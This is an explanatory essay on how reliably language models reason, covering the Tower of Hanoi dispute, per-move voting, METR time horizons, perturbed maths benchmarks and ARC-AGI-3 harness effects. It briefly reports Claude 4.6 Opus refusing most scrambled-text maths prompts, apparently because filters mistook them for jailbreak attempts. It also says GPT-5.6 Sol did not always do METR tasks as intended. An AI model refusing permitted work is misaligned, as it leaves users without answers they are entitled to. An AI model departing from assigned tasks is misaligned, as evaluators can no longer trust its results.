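Sinha and colleagues designed their experiment partly to settle an argument about an old puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks stands on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

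M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three disks, 255 with eight, and 1,048,575 with twenty. When the number of disks is even, a short rule generates every move. The solver moves the smallest disk one peg to the right, returning to the first peg after the third, then makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk, and repeats. For anyone who knows the rule, the puzzle is almost entirely a test of carrying out the steps without error.

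*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. As the puzzles grew, accuracy declined and then dropped to nearly zero, at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. The researchers concluded that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

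The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). One of its two main objections was that a full list of moves takes up a lot of text. At about ten tokens per move, 13 disks need some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed. Some models had written that they would stop listing moves to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well, though he ran only a few trials.

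The other objection concerned a puzzle about actors and their agents crossing a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple had tested such cases and counted them as failures by the models.

Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's reply, which he hadn't meant as a serious rebuttal. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that he called it a joke filled with errors, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying that he intended "obvious satire". One error was the first version's calculation that models would run out of space at six or seven disks, close to where they failed. The corrected version puts the limit at 12 or 13, and Lawsen relied instead on the suggestion that models choose to stop early. The reply's point about the river puzzle is still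 correct.

Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper, dropping the towers with more than 12 disks and the river puzzles with six or more pairs. They defended the rest. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, long before space ran out. A model that had merely decided to save space would have left a short list of correct moves. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 without any randomness in its choice of tokens, and it still failed at eight disks. (This rules out random token choice as the main cause, but a model that always picks its likeliest token can still make mistakes that spoil a long answer.)

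Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each size. To reduce the effect of answer length, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each time from the current position. Gemini still failed consistently at about eight disks or more. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed the puzzle, they did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without progress.

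On river puzzles that have a solution, Gemini usually succeeded, even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That version has an easy solution of 197 crossings, in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back, until everyone is over. Gemini had most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. It had little difficulty with a boat for two, which Apple had used for its three-pair puzzles. The models Apple tested failed those puzzles too, so failure on them appears to depend on the model.

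The evidence still shows that several reasoning models from early 2025 made mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi well before they ran out of space, even when given the algorithm. The results for the impossible river puzzles are not valid evidence of failure, and the experiments do not establish a fundamental barrier. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, warns against concluding much about fundamental limits from the paper, because there was already plenty of evidence both that such limits exist and that they don't matter in practice. Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a language model without the tools that normally come with it, such as a code interpreter. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to study the reasoning itself, and that they already knew how to write the program.

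Compounding errors explain much of the collapse, but the error rate also seems to have risen with the size of the puzzle. A model that gets each move right 98.3 per cent of the time has an even chance of making a mistake by move 40 and only about a 1 per cent chance of completing all 255 moves, so its results could collapse without any sudden loss of ability. At that constant rate, however, it would fail about four in ten of the 31-move puzzles with five disks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with twelve.

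### A million moves

In November 2025, a team based mainly at Cognizant AI Lab used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that isn't a reasoning model, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks. Their system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). It asked the model for one move at a time. Each request contained the rule for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The next request included that move and position but no record of anything earlier.

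For each move, the system collected several answers and accepted one once it was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and everyone who gets it wrong gives the same wrong answer. If the right answer wins, it has k more votes than the wrong one. Now swap all the right and wrong votes, so that the wrong answer wins instead. The swap replaces k factors of p with k factors of (1 − p) and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. The odds in favour of the right answer are therefore (p / (1 − p))^k, which gives

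chance of accepting the right answer = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

For a model with 99 per cent accuracy, this works out as follows.

| Lead required | Wrong moves accepted | Chance of a perfect run with twenty disks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99 |

Each extra vote in the required lead cuts errors by a factor of almost 100. GPT-4.1-mini got roughly one answer in a thousand wrong, so a lead of three votes was enough.

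Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model is right 40 per cent of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes reduces its accuracy to 23 per cent, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to less than 2 per cent. Voting also takes many more votes when accuracy is only slightly above half. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time would need a lead of 42 and about 210 votes per move to have a 95 per cent chance of completing the puzzle, compared with a lead of four and about four votes for a model that is right 99 per cent of the time.

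The formula also assumes that votes are independent and that all moves are about equally hard, but the system needed 18 votes at move 10,241. The model received each peg as a list of disks from bottom to top. In several answers, it read one list from the wrong end and moved disk 13 onto disk 14, which was at the bottom of its stack. The right answer won, but the whole run would have failed if such a mistake had been more popular than the right answer on even one move. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this risk by discarding answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 per cent of the time, and in them the model often repeated the same reasoning.

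This method depends on small subtasks. A model with 99 per cent accuracy on each move completes a run of 1,000 moves without error about once in 23,000 attempts, so a vote between whole runs would hardly ever include a correct one. This may be why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on complete answers gave only a slight improvement. When the vote is on a single move, most answers are right, and the system can discard a mistake before later moves depend on it.

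Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. In Apple's tests, where models wrote the whole solution at once, the error rate per move seemed to rise. The two studies used different models and prompts, but the comparison suggests that much of the difficulty came from keeping track of a long answer, and that larger towers are not much harder to solve one move at a time.

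The run shows very little about planning, because every request contained the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code would solve the puzzle, but they were using it to study long sequences of model calls. The puzzle is unusually easy to divide into steps. The positions of the twenty disks give the system everything it needs for the next step, and two correct answers are always identical, so it can count votes by exact matching. Someone revising a long report may need to remember much more at each step, and two good revisions will rarely match. In a preliminary experiment, a version of the system that worked out its own way to divide the task multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and was 95 per cent accurate with six-digit numbers. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important tasks can't be divided in this way.

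### Horizons measured in working time

Most work has no agreed number of steps, so METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The three-minute horizon for models that answer without written reasoning uses the same measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the task lengths at which models succeed 50 and 80 per cent of the time on complete software tasks. The model may take much more or less time than the person did.

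*METR Time Horizons*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, explains the method. METR pays people with relevant expertise to attempt the tasks and records their times, then runs each model about eight times on every task. It fits a curve to the results, which for a task of human length t has the form

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b ln(t)

where P is the chance of success, and a and b are numbers fitted for each model. When P is 50 per cent, the left side is zero, so the 50 per cent horizon is e^(a/b). A large b means that success falls steeply as tasks get longer.

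*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It also found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) remeasured 14 models with a revised set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the uncertainty of the old ones.

METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 and found a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 per cent success and about 3 hours at 80 per cent. Requiring the higher success rate therefore reduces the horizon to less than a fifth of its length. The formula for constant errors predicts a smaller reduction, to about a third. One explanation is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for the model, so that it nearly always succeeds at some short tasks and nearly always fails at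 others. A rough extrapolation of METR's curve from these two figures gives a horizon of only about four minutes at 99 per cent success, so the 50 per cent horizon is a poor guide to how long a task the model can be given when mistakes are unacceptable.

The set of tasks limits what the figures mean. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the original set contained only software engineering and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours, and that AI abilities vary greatly between kinds of work. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so Mythos Preview's true horizon could be much longer. Horizons also depend on models doing the tasks as intended, which GPT-5.6 Sol did not always do.

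The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of how many steps it involves. A person might spend an hour finding one fault in a program or making 500 routine changes to it. A model that makes one mistake in a thousand steps would make all 500 changes correctly 61 per cent of the time, but its success at finding the fault would depend mainly on having a method that worked.

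## Tests of reliability on unfamiliar problems

Testers try to tell a sound method from a suspected shortcut by changing the problems so that only the sound method still works. Examples include planning tasks with renamed objects, taxi rides with forced detours and Go games against a trained adversary. The results are easy to misread because a change can also make a problem harder, easier or ambiguous.

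### Six kinds of change

A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left? Suppose a model correctly answers 22.

The simplest test changes the names and numbers in a problem. If a question about trays of rolls is changed to use 7 trays of 13 rolls, a model that has memorised the question may still give the original answer. Using 6,274 trays of 1,389 rolls also makes the multiplication much harder, so a wrong answer may only show that the model's arithmetic is weak.

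Another test adds an irrelevant fact, for example that five of the rolls are smaller than the rest. Every number matters in most school problems, so a model may have learned to use them all. Such a model would subtract 5 and answer 17. The added fact has to be clearly irrelevant, and this one may not be, because some readers might assume that the baker threw the small rolls away.

Testers can also alter the layout, for instance by writing the words in reverse order. This detects models that depend on how questions usually look. But the model must also restore the text before it can do the mathematics, and it may fail at that first step.

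Testing a model on a longer problem, such as a hundred days of baking and selling, shows whether its method works only at the lengths it has practised. Small errors at each step add up, so even a sound method can fail more often on longer problems, and testers need to compare the result with what the model's error rate per step would predict.

Changing a game's rules can show whether a model applies the rules it is given or repeats what worked under the old ones, but only if the change makes old solutions fail. If a new version of Sokoban lets the player pull boxes as well as push them, every old solution still works, and a model that ignores the change will pass. If each push instead moves a box two squares, most old solutions fail. People may also struggle with a new rule in a game they know well, so human results are a useful comparison.

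A memorised answer or a recipe for one type of problem should be of little help on wholly new problems. However, a failure on a new problem is hard to trace to a cause, because there is no familiar version to compare the problem with. It is also hard to show that a problem is new to a model whose training data is secret.

### Counting what breaks

The usual measure compares averages:

drop in accuracy = accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the variants

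A second measure follows individual problems:

break rate = (problems solved in the original but not in the variant) / (problems solved in the original)

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 original problems and 80 of their 100 variants. Its accuracy has not dropped, but it may have failed the variants of 15 problems it had solved and solved the variants of 15 it had failed. Its break rate, the share of solved problems whose variants it fails, would then be 15/80, or 19 per cent.

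A model can solve a problem and then fail a variant of it by chance. If it answers any version of any problem correctly 95 per cent of the time, it will fail the variants of about 5 per cent of the problems it solved, even though the changes made no difference. Asking the original questions a second time shows how many such failures to expect from chance alone.

Averages hide even more when each problem has several variants. Take a model that is 90 per cent accurate on each of ten variants. If all its errors fall on the same tenth of the problems, it solves all ten variants for 90 per cent of problems. If its errors are independent, it does so for only

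0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

or 35 per cent of problems. If it fails exactly one variant of every problem, it never solves all ten.

The remedy depends on the pattern of errors. Voting, as used on the million-move Tower of Hanoi, helps only with scattered errors. Errors that cluster on particular problems are easier to avoid, but only if someone can identify those problems in advance.

### New names and numbers

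GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems, was for years a standard test of language models. The problems are on the internet, so models may have been trained on them. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, several of whom later worked on *The Illusion of Thinking*, published GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing only the names and numbers in a problem altered models' performance by up to 15 per cent, and that adding a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't reduced it by up to 65 per cent (summarised in Kutakh, 2026, *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*). They concluded that language models rely on pattern matching and not on formal reasoning.

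Kutakh then tested a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 1,000 pairs of problems, each pair made up of an original and a version with only the names and numbers changed. The model solved each problem in three ways: by reasoning in words, by writing one program, and by writing a program step by step and seeing the result of each step.

| Method | Originals solved (%) | Variants solved (%) | Drop (points) | Problems that broke | Problems fixed |
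|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 97.9 | 96.6 | 1.3 | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2 | 95.5 | 1.7 | 31 | 14 |
| Step-by-step programs | 96.4 | 95.0 | 1.4 | 25 | 11 |

When the model reasoned in words, it failed on 18 of the 979 problems it had previously solved (1.8 per cent). Having it write programs instead didn't help. A program does the arithmetic correctly, but if the model has misunderstood the question, the program calculates the wrong thing. The differences between the methods may be due to chance (p = 0.096).

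Haiku's small drop is much better than the worst results of 2024, but it doesn't prove that the model uses a general method. GSM-Symbolic was public before Haiku's training data ended in February 2025, so the model may have seen the variants too. Kutakh did not test irrelevant clauses, which had caused the largest drops. Many of the 1,000 pairs are versions of the same problems, so they provide less evidence than 1,000 separate problems would.

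One of Kutakh's examples suggests that the answer key can be wrong. Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long and already owns 17 flowers. Each flower grows 12 inches wide, Pat needs to leave 1.5 feet between plants, and new flowers cost $6 each. The key gives a cost of $342, while the model answered about $162 every time, whichever method it used. Kutakh attributes this to a basic misunderstanding by the model, but suggests that researchers try such problems on people. The key's answer allows only 1.5 feet per plant, which leaves no room for the plant itself. Allowing 2.5 feet gives 44 plants, of which Pat must buy 27, for $162. The model's reading seems at least as reasonable as the key's. An error like this can make a sound method look unsound, but it doesn't affect the drop in accuracy from originals to variants, because it lowers both equally.

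### Asking for a different number

A model that handles new numbers may still have learned a fixed series of steps for each type of question. *REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by swapping the answer with one of the numbers in the problem, so that repeating the old calculation no longer works. The baker now fills 6 trays equally, sells 50 rolls and has 22 left, and the model must work out how many rolls were on each tray.

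Researchers tested 20 open models on six sets of problems and on reversed versions of them, asking each question ten times. A language model wrote the reversed problems and checked that each had a single answer. Reversal lowered some average scores and raised others. Nemotron-32B fell from 71.3 to 43.8 per cent on a set that mixes mathematics with common sense, but Gemma3-27B rose from 16.4 to 43.6 per cent on competition problems from 2025. Reversal evidently makes some problems easier. The answer to a reversed competition problem, for instance, may be a small number that is easy to guess.

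A model's average score could stay steady even when the problems it solved changed. On MATH-500, some models failed many problems they had solved in the original form and solved others they had failed, so the losses and gains partly cancelled out. Models sometimes gave the original answer to the reversed question, which is a sign of memorisation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues also found that models failed the reversed form of many problems they could solve with new names and numbers, so passing one kind of test doesn't guarantee passing another.

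Models from the same family tended to fail on the reversed versions of the same problems. This suggests that something in a family's shared training affects which problems its models fail, because if the reversed versions were simply harder, models from different families should have failed on much the same ones too. The study could not identify what in the training was responsible.

### Scrambled text

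In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, and rewrote each in 13 ways that changed the text but not the mathematics. Some versions reversed the order of the words or the letters within them. Others mixed two problems word by word, inserted "not not" before adjectives and numbers, or wrote the text along the edge of a rectangle. The prompt explained how to restore the original in every version except the "not not" one, which needs no decoding.

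| Model | Average fall in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52 |
| Nemotron-7B | 53 |

The similar figures for Claude and Nemotron have different causes. Claude refused to answer most of the prompts that rearranged letters or symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged them as attempts to get around its restrictions. A refusal is a failure for someone who needs the answer, but the user can see it, and it doesn't measure how well Claude reasons.

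Nemotron and Qwen did try to answer. They performed fairly well when words had new meanings but badly when the text was broken into separate letters. A familiar word may be a single token, and scrambling it produces tokens that rarely appeared together in the model's training data. When the lines ran alternately left to right and right to left, Gemini solved 99 per cent of the 2024 problems and Qwen solved 16 per cent. When the text ran down one column and up the next, Gemini solved 65 per cent and Qwen about 1 per cent.

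Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is too closely fitted to standard text. The results support a weaker conclusion, because a model that failed to restore the question might still have been able to solve it, and the study did not report how often models restored the text correctly. Answers that reached 32,000 tokens were also counted as wrong, and Nemotron averaged 27,000 tokens on the rectangle problems without getting any right.

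A second experiment avoided this difficulty by leaving the text unchanged. The researchers gave models several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open models, with 7 to 120 billion weights, were less accurate when they had to solve other problems first. In the middle and late layers, the open models whose activations the researchers examined still directed between 10 and 16.5 per cent of their attention to the earlier problems while working on the last one. That could explain the errors, but the researchers did not test this by intervening on the attention.

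Haiku's drop of 1.3 points and Nemotron's drop of 53 per cent can't be compared as measures of robustness, because the models, the difficulty of the problems and the changes to the problems were all different. For someone who will always write questions in ordinary English, the results on scrambled text matter much less than those on new numbers.

### Is written reasoning a mirage?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) made the broader claim that written reasoning works on problems like those in a model's training data but becomes "a brittle mirage" beyond them. Liang and colleagues' experiments, in which models combined familiar steps into longer calculations, seem to show the opposite. Both groups trained models to transform strings of symbols, so their experiments can be compared.

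Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained a model to apply two operations to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Applying two operations in a row gives four possible pairs. The researchers trained the model on three pairs and tested it on the fourth, which used the second operation twice. The model's written reasoning was right every time, but its final answer was nearly always wrong, so only 0.01 per cent of its solutions were fully correct.

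They also found that, as with the mazes, a correct answer was no evidence of correct working. The two operations give the same result in either order, so APPLE becomes CCYRN both ways. A model trained on one order and tested on the other always gave the right answer, but its written reasoning followed the order used in training.

Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, often adding or removing letters to get back to four. Models trained only on problems with a given number of steps failed on problems with a different number.

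Liang and colleagues used five operations, such as reversing a string or duplicating symbols. They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, to write down the current string and the remaining operations after every step.

| Training | 3 steps (%) | 5 steps (%) | 7 steps (%) | 9 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step problems | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three-step problems | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
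| Three- and five-step problems | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Three-step problems, no written reasoning | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

In another test, the model saw one of the five operations only in one-step problems and then had to use it in longer ones. It still solved between 67 and 87 per cent of nine-step problems, depending on the operation.

This is real transfer, but it weakens as the problems get longer. An accuracy of 99.3 per cent on three-step problems means an error rate of about 0.2 per cent per step. At that rate, the model would have solved 98 per cent of the nine-step problems, but it solved only 79 per cent. The steps must therefore have become less reliable as the chains grew, perhaps partly because duplicating symbols produces longer strings.

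| | Zhao, Tan and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly models trained from scratch, with 62,000 to 3 billion weights | Qwen3-4B, already trained on text |
| Operations | Two in the main experiments | Five |
| Training data for the main test | Three of the four possible pairs | Chains of three steps |
| What was new in the test | The fourth pair | Chains of up to nine steps |
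| Accuracy (%) | 0.01 | 79 at nine steps |

The training data most likely explains the difference. With only three pairs of operations to learn, a model can treat each pair as a single procedure and never learn that it consists of two separate operations. This is much harder when five operations appear in many different orders, and writing out the remaining operations makes every step look alike. Earlier training on text may also help, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao, Tan and colleagues found similar failures when they further trained Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B on their own data.

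Their models quickly learned the missing type in a further round of training, though that type made up only about 0.015 per cent of the data. The researchers take this as more evidence that models depend on having seen similar examples, but it could equally mean that the models had already learned most of what they needed.

In their most extreme test, the models had to use an operation that had never appeared in training, and they always failed. But training only on letter strings gives a model no information about what a new operation does, and a person in the same position would fail too. Liang and colleagues did not test unseen operations.

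Zhao, Tan and colleagues support their argument with a theorem. In simplified form,

error on the test ≤ error in training + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more training data

where B is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ measures how much the training and test problems differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. This guarantees a small error when the model has learned its training problems well from plenty of data and the test problems are similar. It doesn't predict a large error when they differ. If every test problem is of a kind the model has never seen, Δ is 1 and the limit is above B, so the theorem allows any result from complete failure to complete success. The nine-step problems are such a case, and the model solved most of them.

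The dispute is therefore largely about whether a model has learned the individual steps separately. This is hard to know for a commercial model because its developer usually keeps the training data secret.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test models on problems that are new in almost every respect. It consists of small computer games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. A player can use up to five keys, undo moves and select squares. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and in later levels the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

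The ARC Prize Foundation explains the design of its test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation had found signs that models were trained on puzzles like those in earlier versions. When it gave Gemini 3 such puzzles as grids of numbers, the model's reasoning included the names of the colours that the puzzles conventionally use for those numbers, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the test's name. The foundation concluded that a test's secret problems have to differ from the published examples, because a developer can generate millions of problems similar to the examples and train on them.

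The designers of the new games tried to measure novelty directly. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate programs put together, they considered the games too similar. They also avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and checked that random play would not complete any level after the first. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and the rest are for official testing and competitions.

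The score depends on how quickly a player learns as well as on finishing. *Schema* (2026) describes it as a comparison with the number of actions people need on their first attempt, with a quadratic penalty for using more and greater weight for later levels. If people need h actions on a level and the model needs a larger number a, its credit is

(h / a)²

so taking twice as many actions earns a quarter of the credit. This discourages trying everything, but thinking costs nothing, however long it takes.

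In March 2026, the best models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the same model on the same 55 games, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model.

The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes and discards the rest of its reasoning. If the notes leave out a rule or half of a plan, the model has to work it out again. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

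| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Preserving Astra's reasoning made far more difference than increasing its reasoning effort. With no reasoning effort, Astra did better on the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort on the standard harness. It therefore seems able to work out the rules of nearly all the games, and many of its failures on the standard harness probably came from losing track of what it had learned. GPT-5 had a similar handicap when it had to solve 8-puzzles one move at a time without a record of its plan.

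ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9 per cent Astra scored with the Provider Adapter to the 7.8 per cent the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness. Astra's score with the standard harness, 62.7 per cent, is the fair comparison.

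Astra also learned quickly. On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels than the median for people who completed the level, in tests of about 500 members of the public. Astra wrote notes on the games in its own compressed code, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a plan to change the length of coloured mechanisms. In a separate test where it could run programs, it wrote its own search and planning software for each game. Few people would play this way, but the method worked on games that Astra's developers could not have seen in the public set.

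It is less certain how unfamiliar the games were to Astra, because a developer could still train a model on many invented games of the same general type, and ARC Prize does not report how much such practice Astra had. The games are also simpler than most real work, since the same action in the same state always has the same result and every level has a definite goal. A score near 100 per cent is good evidence that Astra can learn new rules of this kind, but weaker evidence about tasks where the rules are uncertain or success is hard to define.

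### Predicting which answers will survive

All these tests require someone to write new versions of a problem and run the model on them. It would be more convenient if researchers could examine a single correct answer, and the model's activations while producing it, and tell whether the model would also solve the new versions.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition in which entrants receive a mathematical problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem. They have to predict whether the model will still be right after changes of that type. The label "not robust" means that the model fails on most of the changed versions.

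The organisers plan to use 180 olympiad-level problems, half of them previously unpublished. For each problem, mathematicians write a template and a short program that calculates the answer, so the organisers can generate as many versions as they need. One template describes a triangle whose side lengths can vary, subject to conditions that keep the problem valid. In early trials, such variants systematically misled leading models, including GPT 5.2, so Haiku's near-perfect results on school problems may not extend to harder ones.

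With at least eight models, the problems give about 1,200 cases for developing methods and 240 for the final test. The organisers tried two simple methods on a small sample, using a DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 |
| Probe on the activations at the end of the question | 58.4 (± 7.5) |
| Signs of confidence while the model writes its reasoning | 69.2 (± 10.1) |

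Both methods did better than guessing, but the margins of error are wide, and the probe's extends almost to 50 per cent. A method could also succeed without recognising sound reasoning. Answers to difficult problems probably break more often, so a probe might only be detecting difficulty. Making the same prediction from the text of the problem alone would be a useful check.

The competition is also easier than the practical task in one respect, because the organisers leave out cases where the model's original answer varies between attempts or where the changes have no consistent effect. Someone using a model has to deal with those cases too. Even at 69 per cent accuracy, almost a third of the predictions would be wrong, too many for anyone to rely on them instead of testing the variants.

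## Deciding what to delegate and how to check the result

Someone deciding whether to delegate a task to a model usually has a record of its past answers but can't reliably tell how it reached them. Many employers would accept such a record from a new employee, but whether they should accept it from a network depends on why the employee's record is convincing.

### The argument from a shared method

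The case for trusting a network less than a person with the same results has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Test results cover only some cases. To trust a system on other cases, we need a reason to think its method works there too.
2. With a person, we have such a reason. People learn similar methods from similar teaching, and we know roughly where those methods work.
3. A network may have learned a different method, and we usually don't know where that one works.
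4. The same test results therefore justify less trust in the network.

Suppose a pupil and a network each get twenty two-digit sums right. Each of them either carries or uses the memorised table and splits longer numbers, which gives the right answer for only 50.5 per cent of three-digit sums. An examiner who knows how schools teach addition might be 95 per cent sure that the pupil carries, but only 50 per cent sure that the network does. The chance of a right answer to a three-digit sum is then

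pupil: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.505 ≈ 0.975

network: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.505 ≈ 0.75

More two-digit sums would not narrow the gap. The conclusion holds even if the network's method is no worse. The network may carry digits correctly, but the examiner has less reason to think so.

There is some evidence that knowledge of people helps us predict people but not models. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which participants guessed how a person or a language model would do on one task from how they did on another. The participants guessed well for people and poorly for language models.

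### Trust without a shared method

Broader testing can replace knowledge of the method. If the network in the example gets ten random three-digit sums right, the chance that it uses the table falls from 50 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, since the table would pass such a test only once in about 900 attempts. The examiner doesn't even need to list the possible methods. If a system fails at a rate p, its chance of passing n random tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

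p ≈ 3 / n

so after 300 tests without a failure, an examiner can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. The calculation is the same for a person and a network. But it applies only to tasks drawn in the same way as the tests, and it becomes expensive when failures have to be rare. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests without a failure. KataGo's users missed the ring attack for years, probably because such positions were rare in their games.

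Another objection is that people's methods vary too, and an employer seldom knows which one an employee uses. This weakens the second premise, but people's failures still follow a pattern. Someone who gets easy problems wrong will usually get hard ones wrong as well. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 school mathematics problems and found no such pattern. It got 82 per cent right, compared with 67 per cent for people, but the problems people found hard were no harder for it than the others. A few well-chosen questions can show roughly how good a person is at mathematics, but they would have been a poor guide to that model. (ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and the failures of newer ones may follow human difficulty more closely.)

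A stronger objection is that users need to predict a tool's failures, and sharing its method is only one way to do so. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculator, which people use without hesitation although it is very unlike a person. But a calculator has a narrow range and a method its designers know, whereas a language model accepts almost any question and its developers can explain only a small part of how it answers.

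Researchers might eventually supply the missing knowledge by examining a model's activations. Štefánik and colleagues have in mind an organisation choosing between models with similar scores but very different reliability. Their early methods are still too inaccurate for this.

These objections show that test results justify less trust in a network when the next task differs from the tests, nobody understands its method, and nobody can check the answer.

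### What people expect a model to do

People decide what to delegate by forming expectations, and those expectations affect how well a model serves them. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, put this into a formula. A standard test fixes the questions in advance and calculates

test score = Σ p(x) t(x, f(x))

where p(x) is the share of the test that consists of question x, f(x) is the model's answer, and t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A user doesn't draw questions from a fixed test. They choose what to ask, and their choice depends on what they think of the model. The formula becomes

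deployed performance = Σ h(x | f) t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions to model f that consists of question x. A model can therefore do badly in use either because it gets many questions wrong or because people give it the wrong questions.

Vafa and colleagues introduce the human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), to explain how people choose what to delegate. It is the probability a person assigns to the model answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to another question, x′. Someone who sees a model solve a physics problem may become more confident in its arithmetic but not in its knowledge of Japanese literature.

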